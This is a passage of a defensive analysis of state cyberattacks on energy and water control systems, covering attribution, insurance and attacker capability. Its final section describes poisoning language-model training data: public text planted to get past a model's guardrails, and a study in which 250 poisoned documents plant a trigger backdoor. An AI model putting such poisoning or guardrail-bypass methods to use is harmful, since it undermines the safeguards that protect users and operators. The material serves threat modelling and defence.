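Many industrial plants have separate controllers used only to shut the process down before it becomes dangerous. In 2017, attackers reached these controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They installed malware known as Triton, which worked only on the Triconex line of safety controllers. According to a threat profile from ccinfo.nl, the attackers aimed to reprogram the controllers to cause physical damage or loss of life.

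The attackers failed because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely. The owner then started an investigation, which uncovered the malware. FireEye, the security firm that responded, later reported that the attackers had spent almost a year in the company's networks before they reached the safety system's engineering computer. They also had to understand a communication protocol that the manufacturer had never published. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute over the malware.

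Of the cases here, Triton comes closest to the popular idea of a state attack. A criminal group could have broken into the plant's office network, but it would have had little reason to spend a year learning how to defeat a safety controller, since it could earn as much from a simpler attack. The attackers' purpose is inferred from what they built, and they may have wanted only the option of causing damage later.

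### Iran: from a default password to safety logic

In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began breaking into PLCs made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. CISA (2023) and its partner agencies reported that these PLCs were exposed to the internet and that the group got in with default passwords. In *Cyber Av3ngers Hacktivist Group Targeting Israel-Made OT Devices*, the industrial security firm Dragos suspected that the group had simply scanned the internet for the devices and tried the passwords printed in Unitronics' online manuals. Dragos saw no sign that the group was targeting any particular region or industry.

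CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, compromised at least 75 devices. At the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking water line, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. The link to Iran makes this a state attack, but a single amateur could have carried it out in a few days, which is roughly the capability level RAND calls OC1.

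In 2026 Iranian-affiliated attackers did more with the same kind of access. FBI and CISA warned in April, in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), that a group was disrupting internet-connected PLCs at American water, energy and local government organisations. The attackers installed the manufacturer's own programming software on rented servers and connected to the PLCs as an engineer would. They copied the project files that contain a controller's program and altered the readings on operators' screens. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money. The agencies thought the escalation was likely a response to hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel. Their April warning named PLCs from Rockwell Automation, and they added Schneider Electric and Siemens in July.

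Attacks on water utilities increased sharply in July 2026. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and changed network addresses so that PLCs dropped off the network. CISA reported that some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water, and that some ran their equipment by hand for long periods.

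FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects of attacks on water systems. Loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The FBI also noticed that outside contractors had given several of the victims similar network setups, so an attacker who got into one could probably use the same method on the contractor's other customers. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reported that in many cases the weak point was a cellular modem wired directly to a programmable logic controller (PLC). Even a utility with good security could have such a modem without knowing it, because a vendor had installed it.

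The FBI's July alert did not name a country, and in August *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described the link to Iran as suspected. At the end of November, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed a sustained campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain to CyberAv3ngers. Its report, *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), found that the group had moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) identified CyberAv3ngers as the group behind the earlier attacks on water utilities.

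CyberAv3ngers prepared mostly outside its victims' networks. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), which summarises Unit 42's findings, the group spent 18 months building and rotating a fleet of more than 65 rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software. It did not need custom malware, and because it probably used the same software as legitimate engineers, its traffic could pass for authorised work. Once connected, the attackers could rewrite control and safety logic, which weakened alarms and left operators unable to see or control their equipment.

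In July 2026, a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) traces the claim that Iran-linked hackers were responsible to a single newspaper, the *Telegraph*. Officials said the attack had not threatened the wider grid, according to *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (Ynet, 2026). Neither the plant's name nor how the attackers got in is public. *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* (Nozomi Networks) presents it as a low-effort attack that a few basic defences can prevent. That may be right, but Nozomi sells such defences.

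### China: access held for later use

E-ISAC and SANS divide an industrial attack into two stages. Attackers first get into the control system, and may then attack the physical process. In Ukraine, the same people carried out both stages. In pre-positioning, attackers stop after the first stage or even earlier, on an office network from which they could reach the control system when they want to.

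The best-known example is the campaign by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. In February 2024 CISA and other US agencies reported that the group had kept access to some victims' IT networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations. The group typically entered through flaws in internet-facing equipment such as routers and firewalls, then relied on stolen passwords and the administration tools already on the victims' computers. It used little malware, so antivirus software had little to detect.

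Spies also break in quietly and stay for years, so long access alone does not show that an attacker is preparing sabotage. The US agencies concluded that this group was doing so because its choice of victims and its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. MRO, which oversees power grid reliability in part of central North America, similarly says that China more generally has focused on assets with little intelligence value whose loss could disrupt the military or health and human services. For example, a small utility has few secrets that a foreign government would want, but it may supply power to a naval base.

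This is reasonable evidence of intent, but an operator can rarely produce it alone because it sees only its own intruder. A pattern in the targets appears only after someone, usually a government or a large security firm, compares many victims. The example distributor might find an intruder copying its network diagrams and have no way to tell whether the intruder wanted to study the grid or switch it off.

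In August 2026 federal authorities disrupted another operation, or possibly another part of the same effort. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reported from court records that China-backed hackers had used compromised internet-connected devices in a yearslong campaign against targets including the US Department of Energy and power companies. Working through other people's devices makes an attacker harder to trace. The Department of Energy is a plausible target for ordinary spying, so the choice of targets is less clear evidence of pre-positioning here than it is for Volt Typhoon.

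### The cases compared

In the last column, "lesser attacker" means a criminal group or a skilled individual without state support. The entries are judgements based on public evidence.

| Case | Way in | Time inside | Specialist knowledge | Physical effect | Could a lesser attacker have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian distributors, 2015 | Emailed documents, then stolen passwords | Possibly six months or more | Grid control software and substation devices | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours | One company, perhaps; three at once, probably not |
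| Triton, 2017 | Through the company's networks to an engineering computer | Almost a year before reaching the safety system | One make of safety controller and its unpublished protocol | Unplanned but safe shutdown | Very unlikely |
| Unitronics PLCs, 2023 | Default passwords on exposed devices | Not public, but hours would have been enough | Almost none | One pump reportedly shut down; disruption elsewhere | Yes |
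| Volt Typhoon, reported 2024 | Flaws in internet-facing equipment, then stolen passwords | At least five years in some networks | Each victim's network and how staff administer it | None known | The break-ins, yes; years of hidden access to many operators, probably not |
| US PLCs, 2026 (Iran only suspected in the July water attacks) | Exposed devices, reached with ordinary engineering software | Not public; 18 months of preparation outside | PLC programming | Flooding, lost pressure, boil-water notices, manual operation | One site, yes; the whole campaign would take an organised group |
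| UK power plant, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Small plant offline for four days | Unclear |

Only Triton clearly needed rare technical skill at the decisive step. In the attacks on Ukrainian distributors in 2015 and on PLCs in 2023 and 2026, the attackers gave commands that the equipment was designed to accept from anyone who could log in or connect. An operator who assumes that states always use zero-days might spend heavily on detecting unknown flaws while leaving a PLC reachable through a cellular modem.

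### What set the states apart

State attackers differ from criminals most consistently in their patience. They spent months in the Ukrainian distributors' networks, nearly a year working towards the Saudi safety system, and at least five years in the networks of some of Volt Typhoon's victims. CyberAv3ngers spent 18 months building servers. Criminals can be patient too, but they eventually need income, and each extra month of access costs money and adds to the risk of discovery. A government can pay a team for years without expecting any income from it.

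States have also attacked many targets at once, either by coordinating separate attacks or by exploiting a weakness the targets shared. The attackers in Ukraine worked out how to operate three companies' systems and timed the three attacks together, which would have taken a lot of staff. CyberAv3ngers reached dozens of sites in 2023 because so many used the same controller with the same password. Attacking 75 devices this way takes little more work than attacking five. If several utilities suffer the same attack on the same day, that may reflect how much equipment they share more than the size of the attacker's team.

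Attackers' knowledge of the physical process varies more. An attacker who wants a specific result, such as a blackout at a chosen time or a safety system that fails to act, has to know what the equipment will do. One who is content with any disruption can change settings and see what happens. CyberAv3ngers began by defacing screens and in 2026 was altering safety logic. The stolen project files may help explain this change, because they describe how a controller runs its part of the plant. With such files, an attacker could learn much more about the process within months without hiring anyone. An adversary model that rates the attacker's knowledge as low therefore needs review after any such theft.

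The clearest sign of a state attacker is that it may hold access without using it. Volt Typhoon's known intrusions caused no known physical effect in five years. Extortionists eventually have to reveal a break-in to demand money, and activists usually want publicity. Only an attacker with a political or military purpose gains much from a capability it may never use. This behaviour is the hardest for an operator to plan for, because the network works normally until the intruder's government decides to use that access.

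None of these four traits appears in every case. In the Unitronics attack, CyberAv3ngers showed breadth but little patience and almost no knowledge of the process, and it advertised its access on the victims' screens.

### Why the public record misleads in both directions

Investigators found the Ukrainian and Saudi operations because the lights went out in one case and a plant shut down in the other. An intruder who only watches and waits causes no such disruption, so the record contains a disproportionate share of attacks that were conspicuous, careless or unlucky. If the Triton malware had not tripped the controllers, the intruders might have stayed in the plant much longer.

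RAND warns that counts of known incidents understate what states can do, and adds that most well-resourced, long-term intrusions last for years before discovery. It cites a rare piece of evidence about the true numbers, a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. That figure, which came from leaked documents and covers only one country in one year, is far higher than what victims and outside researchers had counted.

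Reporters and officials call an attack a state attack because of who ran it, whatever its sophistication, so the same statistics include both Triton and attempts to log in with a default password. Attackers with no proven state backing exploit similar weaknesses. *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), from the US intelligence centre CTIIC, covers both Iran-affiliated and pro-Russia attackers and attributes the exposure of control systems to outdated software, poor passwords and default credentials. *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure*, from the FBI, CISA and their partners, describes the hacktivists' attacks as less sophisticated and lower in impact.

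Attackers also have reasons to exaggerate. The threat intelligence company KELA (2026) followed pro-Russian and Iranian-linked campaigns against water and energy systems and found that some of the damage the groups claimed did not hold up when checked. A screenshot of a control panel shows only that someone reached the panel, so it can't confirm that a valve moved. The attacker's identity may stay in doubt even when the damage is real, as it did after the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy sector.

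These two errors do not cancel out, because an operator who averaged the known cases would get an attacker of middling skill who resembles none of them. The crude attacks are good evidence of what happens often, and any operator with an exposed PLC should expect one. For the most capable attackers, the record sets a minimum but not a maximum. Attackers have already defeated the defences of a plant with a dedicated safety system, and have stayed inside American utilities for five years.

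### Did any of these attacks target AI?

None of the published accounts of these cases identifies an AI component as the target, but this is weak evidence that AI components are safe. The attacks of 2015 and 2017 came before most utilities had much AI to attack. Many of the 2026 victims were water utilities whose PLCs anyone could reach over the internet, so their attackers didn't need to use a harder method.

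Investigators might also miss such an attack. They can compare a PLC's program with a saved copy, and the FBI reported that one organisation discovered altered project files by noticing differences across several sites. A machine-learning model has no program that an engineer can read line by line. By comparing the model with a saved copy, investigators could detect that someone had replaced it, but not that someone had fed it false data during training. If utilities keep as few records of their AI systems as Wilden's expert believed, tampering would be even harder to find.

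An attacker can also affect an AI component without targeting it or knowing it exists. In 2026, the Iranian-affiliated group altered the readings on operators' screens. If an attacker changed the example distributor's stored meter readings in a similar way, the load forecaster would learn from the false values.

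## What does attribution tell a planner about capability?

When investigators name the group behind an attack, a planner can use any public record of the group's earlier attacks to fill in parts of the adversary model. How far to trust the result depends on how the investigators identified the group and how well a group's past attacks predict its next operation.

### From traces to a name

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in and what happened next. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information, such as current politics, and develop competing explanations. At the strategic level, leaders and senior analysts test the explanations and judge who was responsible and why. The analysts Rid and Buchanan consulted distrusted fixed checklists, and an investigation can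 start at any level. Most public cases still go through roughly the same four steps.

Investigators first collect technical traces, including internet addresses, copies of malicious files, and habits such as always following one style of phishing email with the same kind of remote login. Working hours can also be a trace. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, they pointed out that activity on the officers' servers followed the Shanghai business day, with a break for lunch.

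Analysts group incidents that share traces, such as servers or code, into a cluster, assuming that the same people were responsible. This often works because attackers reuse both to save effort. But security companies name clusters themselves and draw the boundaries differently, so one company may count a single campaign where another counts two. Analysts can also follow a cluster for years without knowing who is behind it.

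Investigators usually need evidence from outside the victim's network to link a cluster to an organisation. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, traced the online handle "cpyy" through registration records to a person named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album contained pictures of military hats and an office, which Hartley used to locate the headquarters of a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. Few intruders are so careless, but governments can use sources that companies lack. After foreign spies broke into US defence and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators used intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

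The last step in attribution is political, because a government that knows who carried out an attack may still keep it secret to protect its sources or avoid a confrontation. In a 2012 speech, US defence secretary Leon Panetta described an attack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, but never explicitly connected the two. Official silence is therefore only weak evidence that nobody knows who was responsible.

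Analysts usually rate their confidence in an attribution as low, medium or high. The rating describes how good they think their evidence is. It isn't a probability, and two companies may mean different things by "medium". Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow from the technical work to the political judgement, since a log can show how an intruder logged in but not who gave the order. Analysts can therefore be very sure that two attacks used the same server but much less sure which government paid for it.

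### From a name to a capability assumption

Suppose investigators tell the example distributor that its intruder is Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group suspected of the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. The planner can then copy much of that group's record into the adversary model. The modeled attacker can now operate another company's grid software, write malware that sends commands to substation equipment, and is willing to wait at least several months. Its aims include destruction, since ESET, a Slovak security company, investigated more than ten destructive incidents in 2025 that it attributes to Sandworm, nearly all in Ukraine.

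A group's past attacks give the planner a minimum estimate of its capability. If a group has cut off a city's power once, the planner should assume that it can do so again, unless there is evidence that it has lost the people or tools. This estimate is only as reliable as the attribution, and it describes what the group can do at full effort. A state group may assign only two junior staff for a fortnight to an attack on a small distributor.

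The record of attributed operations doesn't show the most a group can do. It omits undiscovered operations, and it reflects the defences the group happened to meet, because attackers have little reason to use a difficult method where an easy one works. For example, a group that got into 30 sites with default passwords has shown nothing about what it would do at a site that had changed them.

Groups also change their tools and use access that other groups have gained. ESET rarely sees Sandworm reuse a destructive program, so a list of the group's past malware is a poor guide to its next attack. In 2025 ESET confirmed that another group, UAC-0099, was breaking into Ukrainian organisations and then passing the access to Sandworm. An adversary model based on only one group's record would have left out the other's role in those attacks.

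Analysts sometimes infer who an attacker is from what it can do. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used four or five zero-days, and its makers would have needed the same model of centrifuge to test it on. Rid and Buchanan inferred that probably no non-state group and few governments could have done this. Because this attribution to a state is based on the attacker's capability, it gives a planner no further evidence of that capability.

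### False flags, shared tools and proxies

In February 2018 malware known as Olympic Destroyer wiped computers belonging to the organisers of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Early analyses pointed variously to North Korea, China and Russia. One clue that looked unusually strong was a hidden record, inside the malware file, of the software used to build it. The record matched malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the record did not fit the rest of the file, and concluded that someone had copied it there to incriminate Lazarus. In 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and ESET lists it among Sandworm's operations.

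A planner who had accepted the first clue would have judged the attacker by the wrong group's record. Lazarus steals money on a large scale, so the planner might have strengthened the payment systems and given less attention to sabotage. Forgery is a risk with published evidence in general. Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing evidence usually came from an attacker's mistake, or from a method whose traces the attacker had not considered. Once analysts publish such a clue, other attackers can plant it. Language settings and working hours are especially easy to fake.

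Shared tools cause similar errors without any intent to deceive. The security company FireEye described "digital quartermasters" that supply the same software to several groups, and many intruders use programs that anyone can download. Code that only one team possesses is better evidence of who is responsible. Researchers were reasonably certain that the makers of Stuxnet had also written a later spying program, Duqu, because the two shared important parts that were not widely available. Even when a shared tool doesn't identify the intruder, a planner can infer that the intruder is now able to do what the tool does, whether they built it or bought it.

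AI may leave investigators with fewer traces of an attacker. Code written by a language model lacks its user's habits of style. For attacks on AI systems themselves, Banerjee and Aarne warn in *AI Integrity* (2026) that poisoned training data can bias a model while leaving "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system.

Proxies obscure the attacker's capability as well as its identity. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* describes a Russian military intelligence unit that worked with criminals, and with a company called IMPULS, to recruit hackers from universities. It also reports that Russia has used passwords stolen with Lumma Stealer, a criminal tool, for espionage. An operator who catches a student recruit sees only the recruit's skills, but the sponsor may have much better people in reserve. It is safer to assume that the sponsor will use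 them if the target matters enough.

### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck wind and solar farms, a large heating plant and a manufacturing company in Poland. A month later, the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency response team, concluded that one attacker was behind all of these attacks. Attackers also struck a second heating plant that day, but the public did not learn of it until August 2026.

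The attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms. Each farm had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. Once inside, the attackers used factory-set passwords to reach and damage the controllers that connect the farms to the distribution companies. The distributors lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska judged that even the loss of all 30 would not have affected the stability of the national grid. Some operator computers no longer had the default password. The attackers tried to guess the new one, failed, and did not damage those computers.

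The large combined heat and power (CHP) plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Between March and July 2025, intruders in its network took a particular interest in computers with "scada" (industrial control software) in their names and stole its central database of accounts. Intruders were active there again late in the year. On 29 December they used the company's own system for managing computers to distribute DynoWiper, a program that destroys files. Security software detected changes to decoy files and halted DynoWiper on more than 100 machines. The attackers altered the program and tried again the same day, without success. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the spring and winter intruders were the same people, although their behaviour was consistent.

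The manufacturer seems to have been a target of opportunity. Somebody had already published its firewall settings, including on a forum that criminals use. The attackers used a different wiper against it, LazyWiper, which CERT Polska thinks a language model largely wrote. One of the wiper's routines was apparently meant to destroy files faster than simply overwriting them, but was much slower.

#### What investigators found later

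At about seven that morning, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at a smaller CHP plant, which heats the homes of some 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the company assumed one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake, and reported the stoppage to CERT Polska only for its information. CERT Polska knew of the day's other attacks and decided to investigate.

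CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack on a heating plant back to a wind farm. The attackers used the wind farm's cellular router to enter a private mobile network, which a distribution company used to communicate with equipment at many sites. The network let any device connect to any other, and a controller at the heating plant still had its default password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route. The investigation took more than three months because few logs had survived. The attackers had wrecked the controller through which they entered the plant, and the plant's staff had erased the PLCs' records by resetting them to get the turbine running again. The staff restarted it quickly, and no customer lost heat or power.

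CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) announced these findings on 8 August and called the attack considerably more complex than investigators had first believed. The public record had previously shown that the attackers cut communications and failed to wipe a heating company's computers. The report added that they had found an unfamiliar route into a second plant, studied it for a week and stopped its turbine. For more than seven months, any planner who used the public record to estimate attackers' minimum capability had therefore estimated it too low.

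If the example distributor uses such a mobile network for its substations, an attacker could enter through a wind farm that the distributor neither owns nor inspects. CERT Polska recommends treating these networks as untrusted, whoever the expected attacker is.

### Which Russian service was it?

Everyone who has named a culprit has named a group linked to Russia, but they disagree about which one. ESET (2026) first attributed the whole attack to Sandworm with medium confidence. About a week later, it limited the claim to the wiping because it could not see how the attackers had got in. DynoWiper resembled a wiper that ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence, and both were spread in a similar way. The main argument against the attribution, which ESET also published, is that Sandworm had usually worked covertly in Poland or disguised its destruction as ransomware.

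Dragos, which was helping respond to the attack, agreed with ESET. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack to ELECTRUM with moderate confidence. Dragos' *ELECTRUM* identifies the group as responsible for the Ukrainian grid attacks of 2015 and 2016.

CERT Polska looked mainly at the servers and routers the attackers had used, and reached a different conclusion. This infrastructure largely matched that of a cluster that Cisco calls Static Tundra, CrowdStrike calls Berserk Bear, Microsoft calls Ghost Blizzard and Symantec calls Dragonfly. The Hacker News (2026) reported that analysts link this cluster to Centre 16, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The FBI had made the same connection in August 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*. CERT Polska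 noticed similarities between DynoWiper and Sandworm's tools, but found them too general to settle whether Sandworm had taken part. LazyWiper had no distinctive features that could help identify the attackers.

On 13 July 2026 the UK, together with EU member states, attributed the attack to Centre 16. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, a statement on behalf of the EU, accused the unit of sabotaging Polish infrastructure, including CHP plants. Neither the UK nor the EU text gives evidence or a confidence level. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the EU's position the same day but did not mention the December attack.

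| Who | When | Name given | Stated confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESET | January 2026 | Sandworm (military intelligence, GRU), for the wiping only | Medium | Malware and how the attackers spread it |
| Dragos | January 2026 | ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm | Moderate | Its work on the response |
| CERT Polska | January 2026 | Static Tundra; undecided on any role for Sandworm | None stated | Servers and routers |
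| UK government and EU states | July 2026 | FSB Centre 16 | None stated | Not public |

Public sources continued to differ on attribution after the governments' statement. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks*, an entry in a widely used attack catalogue, records both attributions. ESET still named Sandworm in a report covering the period to March 2026, according to *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*, a Polish news article from June.

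Both answers could be partly right. ESET suggests that another group may have done the preparation and handed the target to Sandworm. However, CERT Polska found Static Tundra's infrastructure at later stages too, including the connections the attackers used to deploy the wiper and damage server disks. A handover before the destruction would explain that only if the two groups shared servers. The governments may have secret evidence that settles the question, but a planner outside government can't assess it.

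Official claims about the attack's potential need the same care. The UK government said the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. In its technical account, CERT Polska describes a plant that supplies *heat* to almost that many customers, and it found no danger to grid stability.

#### What each answer would mean for a defender

The two names lead to different adversary models. The last two rows of this table are judgements about what follows from each group's record.

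| | Sandworm | Static Tundra |
|---|---|---|
| Public record before the attack | Blackouts in Ukraine and many wiping attacks | Strong interest in the energy sector and an ability to attack industrial devices, but no known destruction |
| What a planner would have expected | Sabotage, perhaps soon after the break-in | Long, quiet spying |
| What a planner would have protected first | Accounts that can install software on every computer; backups; manual operation | Routers and firewalls; stored network diagrams; long-term logs |

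If the large heating plant had found its intruders in the spring of 2025 and correctly identified them as Static Tundra, the company could reasonably have planned for information theft, based on the group's record. By the end of the year, if CERT Polska is right, the same group was trying to destroy the plant's computers. Correct attribution would then have led the company to underestimate the group, because its record showed only the minimum it could do.

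The attackers got in through logins that required only a password, and did much of their damage with default passwords. These are the most urgent weaknesses to fix, whether an operator expects the FSB, the GRU or an amateur.

### When does attribution change a decision?

Return to the example distributor, which has found an intruder copying its network diagrams. Before looking further, its planner puts the probability that the intruder is a state attacker at 0.2. Investigators then discover that the intruder connected through servers that researchers associate with a state group. The planner estimates that a state attacker would leave this evidence with probability 0.6, and any other attacker with probability 0.1. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule combines them:

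P(state | evidence) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

Now suppose that criminals have begun to imitate the group or rent the same servers. The probability that a non-state attacker would leave this evidence rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the result falls:

P(state | evidence) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 0.33

The planner is considering two controls that would help only against a state attacker. Each would prevent an expected loss of $1 million if the intruder is a state. The first costs $250,000, so it is worth buying if the probability that the intruder is a state exceeds 0.25. The second costs $500,000, so it is worth buying only if that probability exceeds 0.5.

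| Probability that a non-state attacker would leave this evidence | Probability that the intruder is a state | $250,000 control | $500,000 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | Buy | Buy |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | Buy | Break-even |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | Buy | Do not buy |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | Break-even | Do not buy |

The distributor should buy the cheaper control whether or not imitation is common, so it has no reason to wait for investigators to agree. Attribution is worth paying for only where it could change a decision. The distributor might therefore sensibly pay for more analysis before spending $500,000 on the more expensive control, as long as that analysis could move the estimate across 0.5.

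The starting estimate also affects the decision. A distributor that supplies a naval base might start at 0.5 instead of 0.2. Its estimate would then rise to 0.67 even with widespread imitation, and it would buy both controls. Starting estimates are guesses, so a planner should try several and see whether the decision changes. If a control also stops criminals, its threshold is even lower, and for one that costs as little as changing a default password, the threshold is practically zero.

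ESET and CERT Polska disagree about which group was responsible in the Polish case, but both candidates are Russian state groups, so the disagreement barely affects the probability that a state was responsible. It matters to a planner only when a control is worth buying against one group but not the other.

### Government help, warning and sanctions

Attribution can come with government advice on defence. On the day of the July attribution, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that Centre 16 was opportunistically targeting infrastructure through compromised routers. Eighteen agencies from 12 countries signed the warning, according to the Scottish political magazine Holyrood. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026) lists some of the remedies, such as replacing old versions of a protocol for managing network devices and turning off a remote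 set-up feature on Cisco equipment. An operator can take these steps without accepting the attribution, since they also work against anyone else who scans for weak routers.

Knowing who the attacker is may help an operator judge intent more than capability. ESET found that Sandworm had mostly spied on its Polish targets until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In October of that year, the group attacked logistics companies in Poland and Ukraine with a destructive program disguised as ransomware. A Polish utility that found Sandworm in its network in 2015 could reasonably have worried most about stolen documents, but by 2023 it would have needed to prepare for sabotage at once. Many operators won't know who is attacking them, as the victims of a still-unattributed campaign against PLCs didn't in August 2026.

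Governments also need to identify attackers before they can punish them. The UK sanctioned 24 people and organisations in July, and the EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations in what EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) called its largest package of cyber sanctions. The UK's announcement describes its targets as military intelligence officers, criminals and staff of a propaganda outlet. It does not identify any of them as a member of Centre 16, the unit the UK blamed for the Polish attack.

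Exposure alone can temporarily interrupt an attacker. Rid and Buchanan note that after the security company Mandiant published a detailed report on a Chinese military unit in 2013, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after publication. That would give an operator time to change passwords and remove an intruder.

### Insurance for state-backed attacks

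Attribution can also affect who pays for the damage. In June 2017 Sandworm used Ukrainian accounting software to spread NotPetya, a wiper that reached companies around the world. The American drug company Merck claimed losses of about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine and that the policies excluded "hostile or warlike" action.

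A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. It held that the exclusion required some form of military action and did not cover a cyberattack on an ordinary accounting software company, whether a government or a private attacker had started it. Proving that Russia was responsible would therefore not have been enough for the insurers to win. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

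Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell specialist policies, had already told its members to write clearer exclusions. Since 31 March 2023, new and renewed stand-alone cyber policies at Lloyd's have had to exclude losses from a state-backed cyberattack that significantly impairs a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. They must also set out a robust basis for deciding which state was responsible. These are minimum requirements, so a policy may exclude more.

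The Lloyd's minimum exclusion removes cover for an attack involving a state only if the attack also does serious harm to a country. The Polish attack probably would not have met the harm condition, since no customers lost heat or power and the national grid stayed stable. The exclusion is most likely to apply to a long regional or national blackout, when a distributor would most need the payout.

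The distributor should therefore check how its insurance policy determines who carried out an attack. Some clauses give weight to a government's public statement, and others let the insurer rely on a reasonable inference until there is one. In the Polish case, companies named Sandworm within about a month, while the UK and EU states took more than six months and named a different intelligence service. A distributor with a damaged control room would have to pay for repairs during that time, so it should ask the insurer in advance whether payments would start before the attacker is identified.

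## Which attacks on AI components need a state's resources?

AI was not a known target in the attacks on Ukraine, Poland or the United States, so most of the evidence on attacks against AI components comes from experiments. These show what an attacker could do with the access and knowledge the researchers gave themselves, but rarely how hard that access and knowledge would be to get. The resources an attacker needs also depend as much on the intended result as on the method. One misleading document may be enough to make the example distributor's switching assistant give bad answers, but it would take much more work to make the assistant recommend a particular dangerous plan on a chosen day and to get that plan past the checks.

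The estimates here use RAND's classes, which run from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (top-priority state operations). These estimates are judgements, because RAND scored only theft, and Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for tampering.

### Training data

The distributor's load forecaster is trained on meter readings and weather records, and its anomaly detector on network traffic. The language model inside the switching assistant was first trained on a large collection of mostly public text. Companies then trained it further on smaller, private sets of examples (fine-tuning). An attacker who tampers with training data (data poisoning) may make a component perform worse in general, or plant a backdoor that changes its behaviour only when a trigger appears in the input.

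#### Public text

Anyone can publish text on the web, so an attacker can poison a language model's first round of training without breaking in anywhere. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that later became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. One person did this alone, which puts the attack at OC1 or OC2.

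Researchers had usually assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. These had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

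The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed also barely changed when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

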